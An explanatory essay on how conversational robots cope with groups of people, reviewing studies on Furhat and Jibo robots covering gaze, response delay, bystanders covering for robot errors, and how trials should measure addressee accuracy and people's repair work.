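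The robot sometimes looked at one person while addressing another. One participant reported that it "clearly looked at me but responded to my partner". This could happen because the robot's gaze normally followed whoever was talking, while the language model chose the addressee from the transcript. Designers can prevent this by using a single choice of addressee to direct both the robot's head and its words.

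In another exchange, the robot carried information from one conversation into the other. A told the robot about a coming trip to Peru. When B later asked for the first travel destination that came to mind, the robot suggested Peru. Abbo and colleagues regard this as a sign of continuity, and it did no harm between friends sitting side by side. If Aiko and Yukio were strangers, the robot would be using her plans in its conversation with him.

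The robot was also slow. It took 1.35 seconds on average to start speaking, and sometimes almost five. The language model accounted for 0.76 seconds of the average. The researchers started timing only after transcription finished, so the silence people heard was longer.

A slow reply causes more problems in a group than with one person. Yukio, alone with the robot, waits for its answer, so the answer still fits, but when Katsu and Mari are both there, one of them is likely to fill the silence, and the robot then responds to a remark they have moved on from. Participants in the shared discussion often changed the subject or started talking again before the robot replied. A delay can therefore make the robot seem to address the wrong person, because by the time it speaks to Katsu, Mari may be the one expecting an answer.

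Abbo and colleagues expect that newer models could give very different results, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. A faster model would shorten the delay but would not by itself correct the speaker's name in the transcript. In this trial, that name was wrong or missing for about a fifth of the discussion even when the system relied on faces.

### From a tool call to a turn of the head

In the Furhat trial, the language model received only text, and other software controlled where the robot looked. In *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human–Robot Conversation*, Lee, Gillet and colleagues (2026) had the language model control this instead. They used OpenAI's Realtime and Google's Gemini Live, which process sound continuously and can also take in pictures. The robot was Jibo, a small tabletop robot with a head that turns.

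A language model can't move a motor directly, so the researchers gave it five tools, which are functions the model calls by writing their names and any necessary details in a fixed format. The surrounding software carries out each call while the conversation continues. The tools let the model look at a person, look at an object, scan the room, search for something, or request the current camera picture.

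When the robot looks at a person, the software repeats these steps about 20 times a second:

1. It finds a point on the person, such as the nose, in the latest camera picture.
2. It measures how far that point is from the centre of the picture.
3. It converts the distance into an angle, using the camera's field of view and the direction the robot is facing.
4. It sends the new direction to the motors. If it can't see anyone, it uses the direction of the voice.

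Suppose the picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, and Mari's nose is 160 pixels to the right of the centre. That is half of the distance to the edge, so the angle is

arctan(0.5 × tan 30°) ≈ 16°

The robot turns its head 16 degrees to the right, which brings her to the middle of the picture. If she moves, the next pictures show a new offset and the head follows her. The model makes one decision, and a fast local program controls the head movements.

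Searching works differently because the object may be out of view. When the robot scans the room, it saves each picture with the direction it was facing. If the user later asks where a lamp could go, a vision-language model scores every saved picture from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request. The robot turns in the direction of the highest-scoring picture and sends that picture to the conversational model. The user sees the robot turn towards a shelf and then hears it suggest the shelf.

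### Six tests with one person each

Lee and colleagues tried this in six situations at home: correcting someone's posture, explaining a problem on a whiteboard, placing a lamp, examining a plant, choosing an outfit and finding misplaced objects. They recorded each situation with four versions of the system, producing 24 videos of about two minutes each. Two annotators decided what the robot should have done at each turn. The table compares their answers with the tool calls of the full version that used OpenAI's model.

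| Action | Share of the robot's calls that were needed | Share of needed calls that the robot made |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the person | 52% | 100% |
| Look at an object | 100% | 19% |
| Search for something | 100% | 70% |
| Request a picture | 100% | 60% |

The robot looked at the person whenever the model called no other tool, which largely explains its perfect score for looking at the person when needed. Its main fault was that it looked at an object in fewer than one in five of the turns where the annotators thought it should. Gemini Live had the same problem, at 17%. These figures are uncertain because the annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the robot should look at an object or search for one, and their overall agreement was only moderate (0.41).

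The two models had average delays of 0.69 and 0.74 seconds, about half the delay of Abbo and colleagues' robot, although the two studies may have measured delay differently.

Each situation involved only one person, so the trial doesn't show whether a model can divide its attention within a group. The model can switch the tool for looking at a person on or off but can't specify which person. For the booth, a designer would have to let the model specify Mari by name, and the software would have to recognize her face. That would bring back the identification errors of the Furhat trial.

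Splitting the work between the model and the local program would still suit a group. Lee and colleagues note that the model makes decisions only once per turn, which is too seldom to control glances lasting less than a second, such as those the quizmaster gave its players. The model could choose the addressees and leave a fast local program to time the looks at each one. The default of always looking back at the current speaker also needs to change, because it favours whoever talks most.

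### When people cover for the robot

People don't always see errors like these as errors. Rudaz and Licoppe, in *‘Playing the robot’s advocate’*, examined a large collection of natural encounters between museum visitors and a robot. While one visitor talked with the robot, others nearby would describe what they thought it was doing, within that visitor's hearing. This gave even the robot's odd behaviour a place in the conversation.

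At the booth, the robot might lose track of Aiko's face while giving her directions and turn its head away. If Yukio tells her, "It's checking the map," she will wait until the robot finds her face again and continues. Because this explanation makes the fault look like a sensible action, she may remember the robot as one that checks its facts.

Rudaz and Licoppe conclude that researchers should be careful about calling a robot "social" before anyone has met it, because its apparent competence comes partly from what people do around it. People can give such help more easily in a group, where one person can watch while another talks. This help may be another reason the pairs in the 27-pair trial had only a slight preference. For example, if the single-user robot answered Mari's question while looking at Katsu, he could tell her that the answer was for her.

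People also compensate for a robot's mistakes by changing their own behavior. Some of Abbo and colleagues' participants said they had to repeat themselves several times because the robot didn't know who was talking. A transcript of only the final, successful attempt would show that the robot understood the request but omit the earlier failures.

### Whether the ratings are too generous

Questionnaires will overstate a robot's competence if people credit it with work they have done for it. The Furhat trial offers some evidence that they do. After the shared discussion, 22 of the 30 participants said the robot had consistently identified the correct speaker. Only 20 said so after the separate conversations, even though the system identified speakers much more accurately there. Twenty-nine of the 30 said the robot had successfully followed the conversation between them and their partner.

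Participants also found the shared discussion slightly more engaging (3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.60), and 20 of them felt that the robot was socially present, compared with 15 in the separate conversations. Even that difference of five people could easily be chance. In the most favourable case, five people changed their answer from no to yes and nobody changed the other way. The probability of all five changing in the same direction by chance is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06, above the usual limit of 0.05. The safest reading is that the ratings did not reflect a large drop in accuracy, not that people preferred the less accurate conversation.

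The ratings of Lee and colleagues' robot show a similar gap. The full OpenAI version scored 4.83 out of 5 for understanding references to objects and directing its attention to them, although it missed four in five of the turns where it should have looked at one. Its searches explain some of the difference, because they also turned the robot towards objects. The same two annotators gave these ratings from videos and had no need to help the robot.

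Participants in the Furhat trial did notice some faults. They rated the timing of the robot's turns at 3.60 in the shared discussion and 3.93 in the separate conversations, which agrees with other evidence that the discussion was harder for the robot. They also complained about delays and mismatched gaze. When asked a yes-or-no question about whether the robot had interrupted or talked over someone, 18 said yes for the discussion and 17 for the separate conversations. These are counts of people, although the paper's text treats them as percentages of turns, so they don't show how often the robot interrupted.

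The ratings are therefore better evidence of how pleasant a conversation was than of how well the robot managed it. People often enjoy a discussion with a friend more than taking turns at a machine, whatever the machine does. The idea that people's repairs raise the scores is still an inference. Testing it would require a trial that counts repairs and collects ratings from the same people.

### What a good trial should measure

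*Human-Robot Interaction in Groups*, a review of research methods, includes a section on moving beyond questionnaires. *A Holistic Evaluation Methodology for Multi-Party Spoken Conversational Agents* (2024) proposes combining people's opinions with objective measures, such as how accurately the robot tracked what its users wanted. A trial should report this accuracy for each person separately. If the robot gives a patient's companion directions to the café but doesn't answer the patient's question about an appointment, it has served only one of the two people, even if the companion is very satisfied.

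The trial should also count the help that people give. Suppose two robots are tested with the same pairs and produce these invented results:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed, out of 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Times somebody had to repeat a request | 3 | 14 |
| Times one person explained the robot to the other | 1 | 9 |
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The robots are almost equal in completed requests and ratings, but the middle rows show that people had to do far more of the work with Robot B. Strangers in a hurry might not make that effort, so Robot B would probably do worse at a real information booth.

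Researchers need to label every remark that people make, including those the robot ignores. Suppose two people make 100 remarks, 40 of them meant for the robot. The robot answers 30 of these, along with 20 that were meant for the other person. If researchers check only whether the robot turned to whoever had just spoken, they could count all 50 replies as correct. Labeling every remark shows that the robot missed 10 remarks meant for it and wrongly answered 20 others. Researchers should measure delay from when a person stops talking to when the robot's voice starts, because that is the silence people hear.

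To measure how much the single-user assumption worsens a robot's performance, researchers should compare the full system with a baseline that differs in only one respect. For instance, both versions could use the same robot, voice and language model, but only one would have speakers' names in its transcript. A second comparison could keep the names and remove the robot's ability to stay silent. The order in which groups try the two systems should vary, as it did in the *ARIS* trial. Partners in that trial also rated each system independently, without being told how the two differed. Independent ratings can show whether one partner enjoyed the conversation and the other didn't.

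Partners still influence each other, so 30 people in 15 pairs provide less information than 30 people tested separately. If *r* is the correlation between partners' ratings, *n* people in pairs are worth about

*n* / (1 + *r*)

independent people when researchers estimate an average. With a correlation of 0.3, 30 participants are worth about 23. Repeated conversations with the same pair add even less, which is why the 27-pair trial is best thought of as having 27 cases and not 108.

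Trials should also include groups of three or more people. With two people, a robot that picks an addressee at random is right half the time, and anyone who realises that a question was not for them knows it was for the other person. With three, a random pick is right only a third of the time, and that person cannot work out by elimination which of the other two the question was for. The robot can also leave out more people in a larger group.
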